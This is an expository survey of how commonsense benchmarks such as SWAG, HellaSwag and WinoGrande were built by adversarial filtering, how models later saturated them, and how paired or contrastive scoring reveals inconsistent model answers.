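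Crowd workers then checked the result. For each item, a worker saw the real ending with five of the surviving distractors, marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The real ending was among the two in 73.7% of cases, and those items stayed in. Distractors that the worker had marked as gibberish or ranked best were dropped. The check was fairly loose. Workers marked a third of the generated endings as likely, and after the first 1,000 items only one worker judged each item.

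The best system at the time scored 59.2%, against 88% for people. A network given only the endings scored about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the filtering had clearly left some clues in them. Zellers and colleagues warned of this because their discriminators used only stylistic features and focused on the second sentence.

### Why SWAG fell to BERT

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG, mostly by picking up on the word choice of the endings. To find out where those clues came from, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on captions from ActivityNet, a collection of YouTube clips that had supplied part of SWAG. This time they used BERT-large as the discriminator and compared two generators. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on endings from SWAG's original language model, but fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a stronger model that OpenAI released in 2018.

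Filtering can only choose among endings the generator wrote, so if all 1,023 carry some trace of the generator, the chosen ones will too. The small networks had missed this trace, so SWAG passed its builders' test but stopped being difficult as soon as a better model was tested on it.

### How HellaSwag was made harder for BERT

HellaSwag used a stronger generator, GPT, and a stronger discriminator, BERT-large. With the WikiHow articles, Zellers and colleagues could also choose the length of the endings. Longer endings give the generator more chances to write something absurd, which both people and BERT can notice. Filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. They chose two sentences, which they call a "Goldilocks" zone because people easily notice the nonsense and BERT usually doesn't. At that stage, people scored 93.5%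 on the WikiHow items and BERT scored 41.1%.

The ActivityNet endings were much shorter than the WikiHow ones, averaging 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 41. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, which is about chance, but people scored only 60%. The program had selected endings that BERT could not tell from the real one, and many of those were also good endings, so people had trouble choosing between them.

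Further rounds of human checking fixed this. Workers saw the real ending mixed with five generated ones, and the builders replaced any generated ending that a worker found realistic. They then kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers agreed most. The human score on ActivityNet rose to 94%. BERT's score also rose during the checking, and it was 51.7% on the finished ActivityNet items, about twice chance. So the items had been hard for BERT partly because they had no single right answer.

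| Model | HellaSwag test score |
|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo (59% on SWAG) | 33.3% |
| GPT | 41.7% |
| BERT-large | 47.3% |
| People, majority vote of five | 95.6% |

On HellaSwag, BERT-large scored 49.7% on activities and topics that also occurred in training and 45.0% on new ones. It made some bizarre mistakes, such as assigning near-certain probability to an ending in which a man sharpening knives next uses the knife to smooth the stone. A copy of BERT-large trained on SWAG instead of HellaSwag scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which supports the view that it had mostly learned patterns specific to SWAG.

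BERT and people were certainly not equal in 2019, but the size of the 48-point gap between them partly reflects how the builders selected items. The program removed distractors that BERT recognised, and the human check removed items on which people disagreed. Such a selection will leave any two test-takers who make different mistakes far apart, even if they did equally well on the original pool.

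To examine how long the difficulty would last, Zellers and colleagues filtered a set of WikiHow items with BERT-base, a model about a third of the size of BERT-large, and then tested BERT-large on it. BERT-large scored 63%, and they concluded that a stronger model than the filter would do better but would not solve the task. Still, BERT-large had scored 41% on WikiHow items filtered with BERT-large itself, so being one size larger than the filter raised its score by about 22 points. They also estimated from the computing time of existing models that, without better methods or hardware, human-level performance would take 10⁹ hours of pretraining on a graphics card of the time, or more than 100,000 years.

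### AFLite, the algorithm behind WinoGrande

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) deleted whole questions, because a Winograd-style question offers two nouns from the same sentence and a program can't replace the wrong one with a harder one. Crowd workers first wrote 77,000 questions in twin pairs. Three other workers then checked each question, and the builders kept the 53,000 for which most checkers chose the official answer, found it clearly better than the alternative, and could not get it from the words around the pronoun alone.

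The builders then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, used another 1,000 to validate it, and discarded all 6,000. They used this model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Their algorithm, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), works only with these embeddings. It takes much less compute than the method used for HellaSwag because the large model runs once and each later round trains only simple linear classifiers.

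In every round, AFLite trains n = 64 classifiers. Each learns from m = 10,000 randomly chosen items and predicts the answers to all the others. An item e with official answer y collects a set of predictions E(e) from the classifiers that did not train on it, and its score is the share that are correct:

score(e) = |{p ∈ E(e) : p = y}| / |E(e)|

AFLite then removes the k = 500 highest-scoring items, provided they score at least 0.75. It stops when fewer than 500 items reach that threshold or fewer than 10,000 items remain. There are about 47,000 items at the start, so each gets around 50 predictions in the first round. Near the end, most items are in the training sample each time, so each gets only about 14.

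A toy example with six items shows one round of filtering. Eight classifiers each train on two items and predict the other four, and the filter removes at most two items per round. The sentences come from WinoGrande's examples, but the numbers are invented.

| Item | Predictions | Correct | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | removed |
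| William climbed only beginner walls and Jason advanced ones because he was "weak" | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | removed |
| Monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "dull" | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | stays for now |
| Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had "less" time | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | stays |
| Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had "more" time | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | stays |
| After the bottle and toy fell, it stopped the "hungry" child's crying | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | stays |

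The "dull" sentence is also above the threshold, but it stays for now because two items have already been removed this round. In the next round, new classifiers train on the remaining four items. If the earlier classifiers got the "dull" sentence right because of a pattern it shared with the removed items, its score may now fall below the threshold, and it will stay in the dataset. Removing items in small batches therefore keeps more of the data. Removing items can also separate twins. About a third of the questions in the filtered WinoGrande have lost their twin, so a guess based on the words the twins shared is no longer guaranteed to be right exactly half the time.

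### What AFLite removed from WinoGrande

AFLite left 12,282 items, which the builders divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. They released more than 31,000 removed items as extra training data. To measure the effect, they reduced the embeddings to one dimension and compared the items whose official answer is the first option with those whose answer is the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q is

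D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence between the distributions is zero when they are identical. It was 2.53 for the full collection. Deleting items at random left it at 2.51, a filter based on associations between single words and answers lowered it to 2.42, and AFLite lowered it to 0.12.

Sakaguchi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that AFLite removed spurious patterns. Their examples are partly convincing. In the monkey sentences, "loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model can match the tone without using the meaning. But people do tend to love things they find exciting, so a model that has learned this association has learned some common sense.

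The fall in divergence doesn't show whether RoBERTa got the deleted items right from a clue or by understanding the sentence. The embeddings came from a RoBERTa model that had already trained on 5,000 of these questions, so they partly encode its prediction of the answer. When that prediction is right, for either reason, items with different answers lie apart. AFLite deletes the items that lie clearly on the correct side, so the divergence measured on the same embeddings has to fall.

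RoBERTa, trained on all 40,938 available training items, scored 79.1% on the filtered test items, and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa was given only the words around the blank, it scored 50.0%, so local word associations no longer helped.

A footnote in the paper reports that both BERT and RoBERTa scored at chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered items. The number of examples does not explain this, since RoBERTa reached 74.7% after training on 10,234 items from the full collection. If the removed items had contained only artifacts, training on them should not have helped with test items from which AFLite had removed the same artifacts. Either RoBERTa also learned something about the task from the removed items, or the test items still contained clues that a linear classifier could not detect, or both.

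Because of the filtering, RoBERTa's 79.1% is its score on only about the hardest quarter of the questions that people had written and approved. If it would have answered 95% of the removed questions correctly, which is only an assumption, its score on the whole collection would have been about 91%, close to the 90.1% it reached on the original Winograd schemas after training on WinoGrande.

### The theory behind AFLite and tests on other datasets

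A year later, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a theoretical basis. They define the representation bias of a dataset S as the accuracy one can expect from a simple classifier that sees only the embeddings Φ:

R(Φ, S, M) = E_T [accuracy on T of a classifier from M trained on S without T]

M is a family of classifiers, such as linear ones, and T is a random part of S left out of training. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least n items with the lowest R. Nobody can compute it for a real dataset, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of items. But R can also be written as a sum with one term per item:

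R(Φ, S, M) = Σ p̃(i), with p̃(i) = (1/|S|) · E [accuracy on item i when i is left out]

AFLite estimates how often classifiers get each item right and removes the items they get right most often. Suppose classifiers get three items right 100%, 80% and 30% of the time. The average accuracy, R, is 70%, and removing the first item would lower it to 55% if the other two accuracies stayed the same. They may change, however, once the classifiers can no longer train on the first item. AFLite therefore measures accuracy again after removing each batch, and its result approximates the ideal subset.

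Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data where they knew which clues were spurious. The points of two classes lay in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and 75% of the points also carried extra numbers that revealed the class. AFLite removed most of these planted clues and left the real task largely intact. In the version with the widest separation, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% after it, while a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

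The experiment is good evidence that AFLite can work, but it was set up so that a linear classifier could use the artifact and could not solve the real task. In RoBERTa's embeddings, a linear classifier may be able to use real knowledge as easily as an artifact, in which case AFLite removes both.

The main test on real data used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the set with embeddings from three models of increasing strength.

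| Version of SNLI | Training items | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 550,000 | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| Random sample | 92,000 | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with a pre-BERT model | 138,000 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The random sample shows that the smaller training set explains only about four of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. The human score also fell by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are genuinely easy. The filter also tends to keep items whose official answer is doubtful, because a classifier cannot predict a mistake.

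Clues remained even after the strictest filtering. RoBERTa scored 48.5% when given only the second sentence, down from 72.0% on the original data, though some of the remaining accuracy may come from the larger share of "neither" items in the filtered set. Filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on two other language datasets from above 90% to 66% and 78%. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, it lowered the best image model's accuracy from 84.4% to 63.5%.

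If AFLite removes shortcuts, models trained on what is left should do better on tests that penalise them. Le Bras and colleagues checked this with HANS, a test in which a sentence repeats the words of another but does not follow from it. They compared RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI, on 182,000 filtered items and on 182,000 random ones:

| Test | All items | Filtered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in another arrangement | 88.4% | 94.1% | 56.6% |
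| HANS, second sentence is a continuous piece of the first | 28.2% | 46.3% | 19.6% |
| HANS, second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first | 21.7% | 38.5% | 13.8% |
| Diagnostic items on world knowledge and common sense | 51.8% | 53.9% | 56.4% |

The large improvement on HANS is the best evidence that the filter removed something harmful. The last row is more relevant to commonsense benchmarks, and there training on a random sample of the same size worked better than training on the filtered one. Training on filtered data evidently made RoBERTa rely less on word overlap, but there is no sign that it improved the model's use of everyday knowledge.

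### Scores on the filtered benchmarks since 2019

HellaSwag started to become easier for models in the year it was published. In zero-shot tests by Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large scored 50.0% on the video-caption part, close to the 51.7% of BERT-large, which had trained on about 50,000 items. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues reported 82.8% for T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters. Their own model, UNICORN, was a much larger version of T5 trained on six commonsense benchmarks together and then on each one separately. Two years after the estimate of 100,000 years on a single card, it reached 93.9%, less than two points below people.

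Progress was slower on WinoGrande. *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported 84.6% accuracy with a three-billion-parameter T5, and UNICORN later scored 86.6%. Sakaguchi and colleagues had estimated from RoBERTa's learning curve that a model would need over 118,000 training items to match people. T5, which is larger than RoBERTa, closed about a third of the gap between RoBERTa and people with the same 41,000 training items.

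| Model | Year | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Trained on the benchmark's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 47.3% | 64.9% | yes |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | – | 79.1% | yes |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 2020 | – | 84.6% | yes |
| UNICORN | 2021 | 93.9% | 86.6% | yes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95.3% | – | not stated |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 95.4% | – | not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 2026 | 88.0% | 81.5% | no |
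| Jev | 2026 | 95.5% | 91.4% | not knowingly |
| People | 2019 | 95.6% | 94.0% | – |

The figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus come from LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the scores of its base model, which was pretrained but not trained further as a chat assistant. The base model is far larger and newer than UNICORN, yet it scored six points lower on HellaSwag and five points lower on WinoGrande. This is most likely because UNICORN had trained on thousands of items from each benchmark and had learned what its official answers tend to look like. The testing method may also account for some of the difference.

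Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, chooses among given options and writes no text. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 91.4% on WinoGrande without being given any examples. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that they tested on the same questions without letting it reason first, scored 15.1 points lower. They cannot rule out that Jev had already seen the questions, because they used the validation items, whose answers are public, and TypeSafe AI does not disclose its training data.

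Later HellaSwag scores are even higher. LLM Reference, another website that tracks scores, lists 99.1% from an internal test by the internet company Cloudflare in October 2026 and 97.6% for a model from the company Nace AI in December. In both tests, the model chose among the options directly, as with Jev, so the site advises against comparing Cloudflare's result with ordinary runs.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) cites a definition by Akhtar and colleagues, under which the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a ceiling. That paper also gives their saturation index, which compares the gap Δ between the leading scores with its standard error:

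S = exp(−(Δ / SE_Δ)²)

If the gap is 0.3 standard errors, the saturation index is 0.91, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high. A gap of 2.2 standard errors gives an index of 0.008, which they class as very low. HellaSwag's validation set has about 10,000 items, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the 0.1-point difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus does not show that either model is better.

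Zellers and colleagues measured the human score on 400 items, so it has a standard error of about one point. Scores from 94% to 97% are all compatible with human level, so it is unclear in which year a model first passed it.

The benchmarks are still useful for weaker models, even though the strongest models have saturated them. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) uses both HellaSwag and WinoGrande to evaluate small models, whose scores have plenty of room to vary between chance and the ceiling.

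### What the closed gap implies

Zellers and colleagues concluded in 2019 that commonsense inference was still unsolved and that models like BERT were "rapid surface learners" of particular datasets. The evidence was strong for BERT. Later scores refute some readers' view that the filtered benchmarks showed a lasting difference between language models and people. The adversary model's poor performance on filtered items is no reason to expect a model with more parameters or more training text to do badly on them.

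High scores alone don't prove that a model has common sense. Zellers and colleagues foresaw that future models might succeed through patterns that BERT could not detect, and tests with the questions hidden showed that HellaSwag does contain such patterns. A score of 99.1% would be consistent with a model using them. On about 4% of the items, the majority of five people did not choose the official answer, so a model that almost never misses must agree with the answer key more often than people do. It may read more carefully than crowd workers, but it may also recognise the style of real WikiHow text or remember the items.

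Lin and colleagues considered the same two explanations when their T5 model beat RoBERTa on WinoGrande. Either the dataset still contained artifacts that a better model could exploit, or models were making real progress. They thought the second explanation deserved more attention than it was getting. They suggested that models might be able to learn commonsense knowledge from text, since somebody may have written about, for example, trying to stuff a tuba into a backpack. Many researchers had assumed that such knowledge was too obvious for anyone to write down.

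### Benchmarks that change with the models

Zellers and colleagues proposed that once a model solved HellaSwag, builders should make another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and discriminator of the time, and see whether models fail again. They would consider the task itself solved, rather than one dataset, only when nobody could build a hard version any more. Sakaguchi and colleagues also called for benchmarks that evolve with the models. The step from SWAG to HellaSwag shows that the idea can work, since BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 47.3% on a task that people still found easy.

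The plan is weak because a builder who can discard whatever a model gets right can nearly always produce a low score. BERT scored at chance on the first version of the ActivityNet items, but people got two in five wrong. The quality of each new version therefore depends on checking that people can answer its items. Scores on different versions are also not comparable, so they cannot show how fast models improve.

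Using generated endings also requires a generator that often writes nonsense and a discriminator that often fails to detect it. Zellers and colleagues accepted that commonsense inference would therefore remain unsolved until text generation was solved. As generators improve, more of their endings make sense, so human checkers will reject more of them as distractors. Under the original criterion, a builder who runs out of usable distractors has shown that the task is solved. But that result would only cover short everyday stories with four endings, and models might still make mistakes in other formats.

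The share of candidate items that survive both the filter and a human check with preset rules would be a fairer measure than the score on each new version. For WinoGrande, it was about one in six of the questions that workers wrote. If builders repeated the procedure with a current model as the adversary, a similar share would mean that the model still gets many clear questions wrong, while a much smaller share, made up mostly of questions on which people also disagree, would mean that few such clear questions can still be written in this format.

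## Small changes that should reverse the answer

HellaSwag and WinoGrande use selection to make their benchmarks harder, keeping some candidate items and discarding others. Researchers can also make an item harder by pairing it with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer, and giving credit only when a model gets both right. This needs no adversary model, and if the second item is well written, each question stays as easy for people.

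Pair accuracy gives a model credit only when it answers both versions of a question correctly. A model that prefers one wording regardless of what the sentence means therefore scores 0%, while random guessing scores 25%.

### Pair accuracy and consistency

Consistency, as Zhou and colleagues use the word, is the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right or both wrong. If a model answers each item correctly with probability p, and its two answers are independent, then

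pair accuracy = p²

consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

RoBERTa-large has a zero-shot accuracy of 0.69 on the Winograd questions. With p = 0.69, the formulas give a pair accuracy of 0.48 and a consistency of 0.57. The next table compares this case with three others.

| Imaginary model | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Single accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, p = 0.69 | 48% | 43% | 10% | 69% | 57% |
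| Guesses | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Makes the same choice in both twins | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows why consistency can't replace accuracy. Consistency measures whether a model reacts to the change at all. The two questions in a pair have opposite official answers and only two options, so a model is right twice or wrong twice only if it switches its choice. Consistency is therefore the share of pairs in which it switched, and a score below 50% means it kept the same choice more often than a guesser would.

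When a study reports only single and pair accuracy, the rest follows from them. A pair with one right answer adds half a point to single accuracy and nothing to pair accuracy, so

share of pairs with the same choice = 2 × (single accuracy − pair accuracy)

If accuracy on single questions, p, is above one half, pair accuracy lies between 2p − 1 and p. People answer 92% of single Winograd questions correctly, so their pair accuracy is between 84% and 92%.

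### RoBERTa-large on altered items

Zhou and colleagues compared pretrained models on eight test sets, using the sentence-scoring method without fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large did best on nearly all of them and had the highest average. They then altered items from three of the sets by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing words, and made 75 altered items with each type of change.

| | Winograd | SWAG | HellaSwag (video captions) | Average, eight sets | Consistency: added | deleted | swapped | replaced |
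|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 56.9% | 59.7% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 24% | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| BERT-large | 61.8% | 68.3% | 39.5% | 59.5% | 26% | 26% | 54% | 27% |
| XLNet-large | 63.6% | 69.2% | 43.5% | 59.6% | 36% | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.3% | 76.1% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 29% | 33% | 55% | 44% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 41.6% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
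| People | 92.0% | 88.0% | 94.5% | 94.5% | – | – | – | – |

More training text generally helped, as did context from both sides of a word. RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but was trained on far more text, and it averaged 61.2% against BERT-base's 56.9%. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which did slightly worse than the original GPT despite being trained on more text. Accuracy mostly fell as items required more steps of inference, which two annotators counted by hand.

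None of these advantages made the models reliably consistent. After Zhou and colleagues added words, RoBERTa-large was consistent on only 29% of pairs, about half the 57% expected if it had answered each version independently at its Winograd accuracy. It therefore answered both versions correctly in at most 29% of pairs. If every alteration reversed the correct answer, as intended, the model kept its original choice in the other 71%.

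With only 75 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. The results for added and deleted words are clearly below 50%, but those for swapped and replaced words (55% and 44%) are compatible with guessing. The human scores in the table are for the original benchmarks, and the study gives none for the altered items. That matters because some alterations are awkward. For example, "People hardly hate wealth" is supposed to be the sensible sentence in its pair, but it is odd enough that some readers might hesitate over it.

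Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models' commonsense knowledge may be superficial. A milder explanation is that a bias towards certain words outweighed the effect of meaning, as in the imaginary model that favoured "trophy". Suppose that b is a model's fixed bias towards the wording of the first of two sentences, and m is the amount by which it favours whichever sentence makes sense. The log-probability of the first sentence minus that of the second is then b + m in the original item and b − m in the altered one. The model gets both right only if m is larger than the absolute value of b.

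In the wealth example, one sentence has "usually" and the other has "hardly", which is a rarer word. If the bias toward "usually" is b = 2.0 and the push from the meaning is m = 0.5 (both invented), the differences are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model picks "usually" both times and fails the pair. If b is 0.3 and m stays the same, the differences are 0.8 and −0.2, and the model passes. The meaning has the same effect in both cases, so a failed pair does not show that the meaning had no effect.

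Sentence scoring can also add its own bias. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that models split some words into pieces, such as "suit" and "case". If the examiner masks one piece at a time, the visible piece makes the missing one easy to guess. Words split into several pieces then score too high, and the model may seem to prefer the option that contains them.

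### Scoring the Winograd twins together

Levesque's test presented one sentence from each pair, and later researchers usually scored both sentences separately. Elazar and colleagues instead gave each group of related items the score of its worst member:

group score(x) = min over j of f(x_j)

Here x_1, x_2, ... are the items in the group, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For twins, the average group score is the pair accuracy. The formula also works for larger groups and for measures other than right and wrong.

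A retrained version of the RoBERTa-large model from the WinoGrande study was tested on complete pairs only. Across 136 Winograd pairs, it got 89.7% of the individual sentences right, and it got both sentences right in 79.4% of the pairs. These scores imply that it failed 28 pairs and got exactly one sentence right in each, because it chose the same noun both times.

On WinoGrande, the researchers could use only 568 of the 1,267 validation items, because the rest had no twin. The model scored 71.5% on these and 78.3% on the whole set, which implies about 84% on the items without a twin. A published WinoGrande score therefore depends heavily on the easier, unpaired items. The model got both items right in 58.5% of pairs and both wrong in about 15%. In that 15%, it reacted to the swapped word, but in the wrong direction.

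Pair scoring does not remove every clue. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the Winograd sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", RoBERTa still chose the right noun for both sentences in 40% of pairs, where guessing gives 25%. On WinoGrande the figure was 31%. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had memorised some famous examples, including the trophy sentence, from web pages.

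A zero-shot test was meant to show how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from the 40,000 training items. It replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the twins. The model had to decide whether "the trophy is too …" should end in "large" or "small", and do the same for the suitcase.

| Model | Test | Single accuracy | Pair accuracy | Same choice in both twins |
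|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, zero-shot | Winograd | 73.9% | 47.8% | 52% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, zero-shot | Winograd | 78.8% | 57.6% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | Winograd | 89.7% | 79.4% | 21% |
| RoBERTa-large, zero-shot | WinoGrande | 54.9% | 12.5% | 85% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, zero-shot | WinoGrande | 58.7% | 20.8% | 76% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 26% |

ALBERT is another masked language model. The last column is calculated from the two before it. The trained model answered the questions in their original form, so its rows are only roughly comparable with the others. Elazar and colleagues also trained a model on each format and found the new format somewhat easier, which makes the low zero-shot scores more striking.

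The researchers conclude that the models perform at chance without training, and that most of the progress on Winograd questions came from fine-tuning. The WinoGrande rows support this, but on the Winograd questions ALBERT scored 57.6%, more than twice the chance level, and still scored 54.8% after the researchers left out sentences solvable by word association. They give WinoGrande more weight because it contains fewer artifacts. But its builders removed questions that were easy for a RoBERTa-based filter, so a low RoBERTa score there is weak evidence of how the model does on ordinary questions.

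Elazar and colleagues make a stronger argument about training. They think training items should teach only the format, because there are too many everyday facts for a training set to cover. For example, one Winograd sentence requires knowing that steel is hard, and a WinoGrande training item contrasts a steel property with a wooden one. A model could learn that fact from the item, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam. As the researchers added training items, pair accuracy mostly rose slowly, but ALBERT's improved abruptly at around 500 items. They acknowledge that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and learned from the items how to use it.

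### True or false statements in pairs

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2021) designed *COM2SENSE* for pair scoring from the start. The benchmark has about 4,000 pairs of statements, and the model judges each statement separately as true or false. One true statement says that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up milk dropped on the floor. Replacing "milk" with "cereal" makes it false.

Crowd workers wrote the statements and earned a bonus when a statement fooled RoBERTa-large. The builders discarded pairs in which neither statement had fooled it. This filtering lowers RoBERTa's score regardless of how common such failures are. To measure human performance, the builders had ten of their best workers judge 200 shuffled statements from 100 pairs the workers had not written. Three workers voted on each statement.

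| | Single accuracy | Pair accuracy | Same verdict on both statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.8% | 12.9% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4% | 33.3% | 52% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% | 36% |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 71.3% | 51.3% | 40% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% | 3% |

All the models were trained on 804 pairs. BERT-base was about as accurate as random guessing on single statements but only half as accurate as guessing on pairs, because it labeled both statements true or both false in 78% of pairs. People scored almost as well on pairs as on single statements because they made few mistakes.

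Singh and colleagues also gave DeBERTa-large both statements at once and asked which was true. It scored 70.6%, compared with a pair accuracy of 45.3% when it judged them separately. Choosing is easier because the model only has to rate the true statement as more plausible than the false one. When it judges them separately, its threshold for "true" must also fall between the two ratings. Much of the 25-point difference probably comes from pairs that the model ranks correctly but puts on the same side of the threshold. Most commonsense benchmarks are multiple choice, so they don't reveal this weakness.

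Training on complete pairs helped more than adding data. DeBERTa-large reached a pair accuracy of 19.0% when trained on 800 statements from 800 different pairs, and 40.5% when trained on 800 statements that made up 400 complete pairs. Increasing the training set from 20% to 60% of the data raised pair accuracy from 41.5% to 48.5%, and nearly all of that gain came between 20% and 40%. Complete pairs penalise a model for relying on the words that the two statements share, as mirrored items did on COPA.

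### Statements about invented things

A model may get a statement right because its training data included something similar about the same objects. *RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent this by replacing the objects' names with invented ones. In one item, a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the model must decide whether a prindag should float "more" or "less" than a fluberg. A masked model fills in the missing word, and GPT-2 chooses between the two complete sentences.

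The researchers began with commonsense rules written in logic, which they call axioms. One says that if A is smaller than B, A is more likely to fit into B. Replacing "fit into" with "contain" changes the correct word from "more" to "less". Swapping A and B or adding "not" also reverses the answer, but a paraphrase such as "put into" doesn't change it. A program generated 257,000 statements from 43,000 axioms, and crowd workers checked 10,000 of them. People also wrote a harder set of 1,600 statements covering 80 axioms, with up to 24 variants of each.

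Without training, all five models scored about 50% on both sets. They were strongly biased toward positive words such as "more" and "easier" over negative ones such as "less" and "harder", and the positive words are about five times as common in print. The benchmark balances the two, so a model that always picks the positive word scores 50%. The zero-shot scores therefore mainly show how strong this bias was, not whether the models understood the axioms at all. People scored 91.7% by majority vote on a sample from both sets.

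After fine-tuning, the best models came close to 90% on the checked statements, but every model stayed near 50% on the hand-written ones. RoBERTa-large did no better on the hand-written statements even after 80,000 training examples. Fine-tuning had largely removed RoBERTa-large's preference for positive words, so that preference no longer explains the failure. Unfamiliar names were not the problem either, since replacing them with ordinary first names in statements about social situations made no significant difference. The models had probably learned patterns in the generated sentences.

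RICA says that a model understands an axiom only if it performs like people on all of the axiom's variants, but the paper's main results are averages over single statements. A pair or group score would show whether a model that scores 50% understands half of the axioms or none of them.

### Whether negation or rare words explain the failures

A model might have the everyday knowledge that an item requires and still misinterpret the words used to alter it. The most obvious such word is "not". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, asked BERT-large to complete "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …". Its first choice was "fly" both times. Across about 3,000 commonsense facts, it gave the same first answer to the plain and negated sentences in 31% of cases, and its rankings of all possible answers were nearly the same.

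They then trained a smaller BERT from scratch on an invented world of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, with equal numbers of plain and negated sentences. If the subjects in a group were good, for example, they were also "not bad". The model reproduced 90% of the sentences it had seen but correctly completed only 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100% on new sentences. BERT can therefore learn to handle "not" when its training requires it, so its errors on negated sentences about birds are poor evidence of what it knows about birds.

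Trouble with negation could explain part of the result on altered items. RoBERTa-large was least consistent when researchers added or deleted words, and the easiest way to reverse a sentence is to add or delete "not". Zhou and colleagues give no separate score for negated items, so the size of the effect is unknown. But negation cannot be the general explanation. Winograd twins typically differ by one ordinary word, such as "large" or "small", and in the zero-shot test RoBERTa-large still made the same choice for both sentences in half of the pairs. In RICA, fine-tuned models did worst on variants that used an antonym, and adding a negation to the antonym did not lower their performance further.

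Rare wording has a smaller effect. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured it with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, gradually replacing common words with rarer ones. On the sentence types where models had declined, their accuracy fell by 6.7 points between the most common and the rarest words. Accuracy among people who gave a definite answer also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%. On the items where people supported the official answer, the models still lost 4.2 points. These are tests of grammar, but if the effect on commonsense items is similar, it is far too small to lower consistency from 57% to 29%. A difference in frequency between the two options, as with "usually" and "hardly", can have a much larger effect because it always favours the same option.

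Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a test that removes this last problem. Each item has two contexts and two conclusions. A piano is in front of Ali, who turns left or right, and the piano ends up on Ali's right or left. The examiner compares the probability of the *same* conclusion after each context:

P(right of Ali | turns left) > P(right of Ali | turns right)

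P(left of Ali | turns right) > P(left of Ali | turns left)

The words in the conclusion are identical on both sides of each inequality, so a general preference for them, b in the earlier formula, cancels out and only m remains. A model gets a full point if both inequalities hold and half a point if one does. The best of 20 open models, with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, and people scored 95%. Because of the half points, a model that scored 80% could have gotten both inequalities right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of items. On spatial relations, the average model scored 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and people scored 96%.

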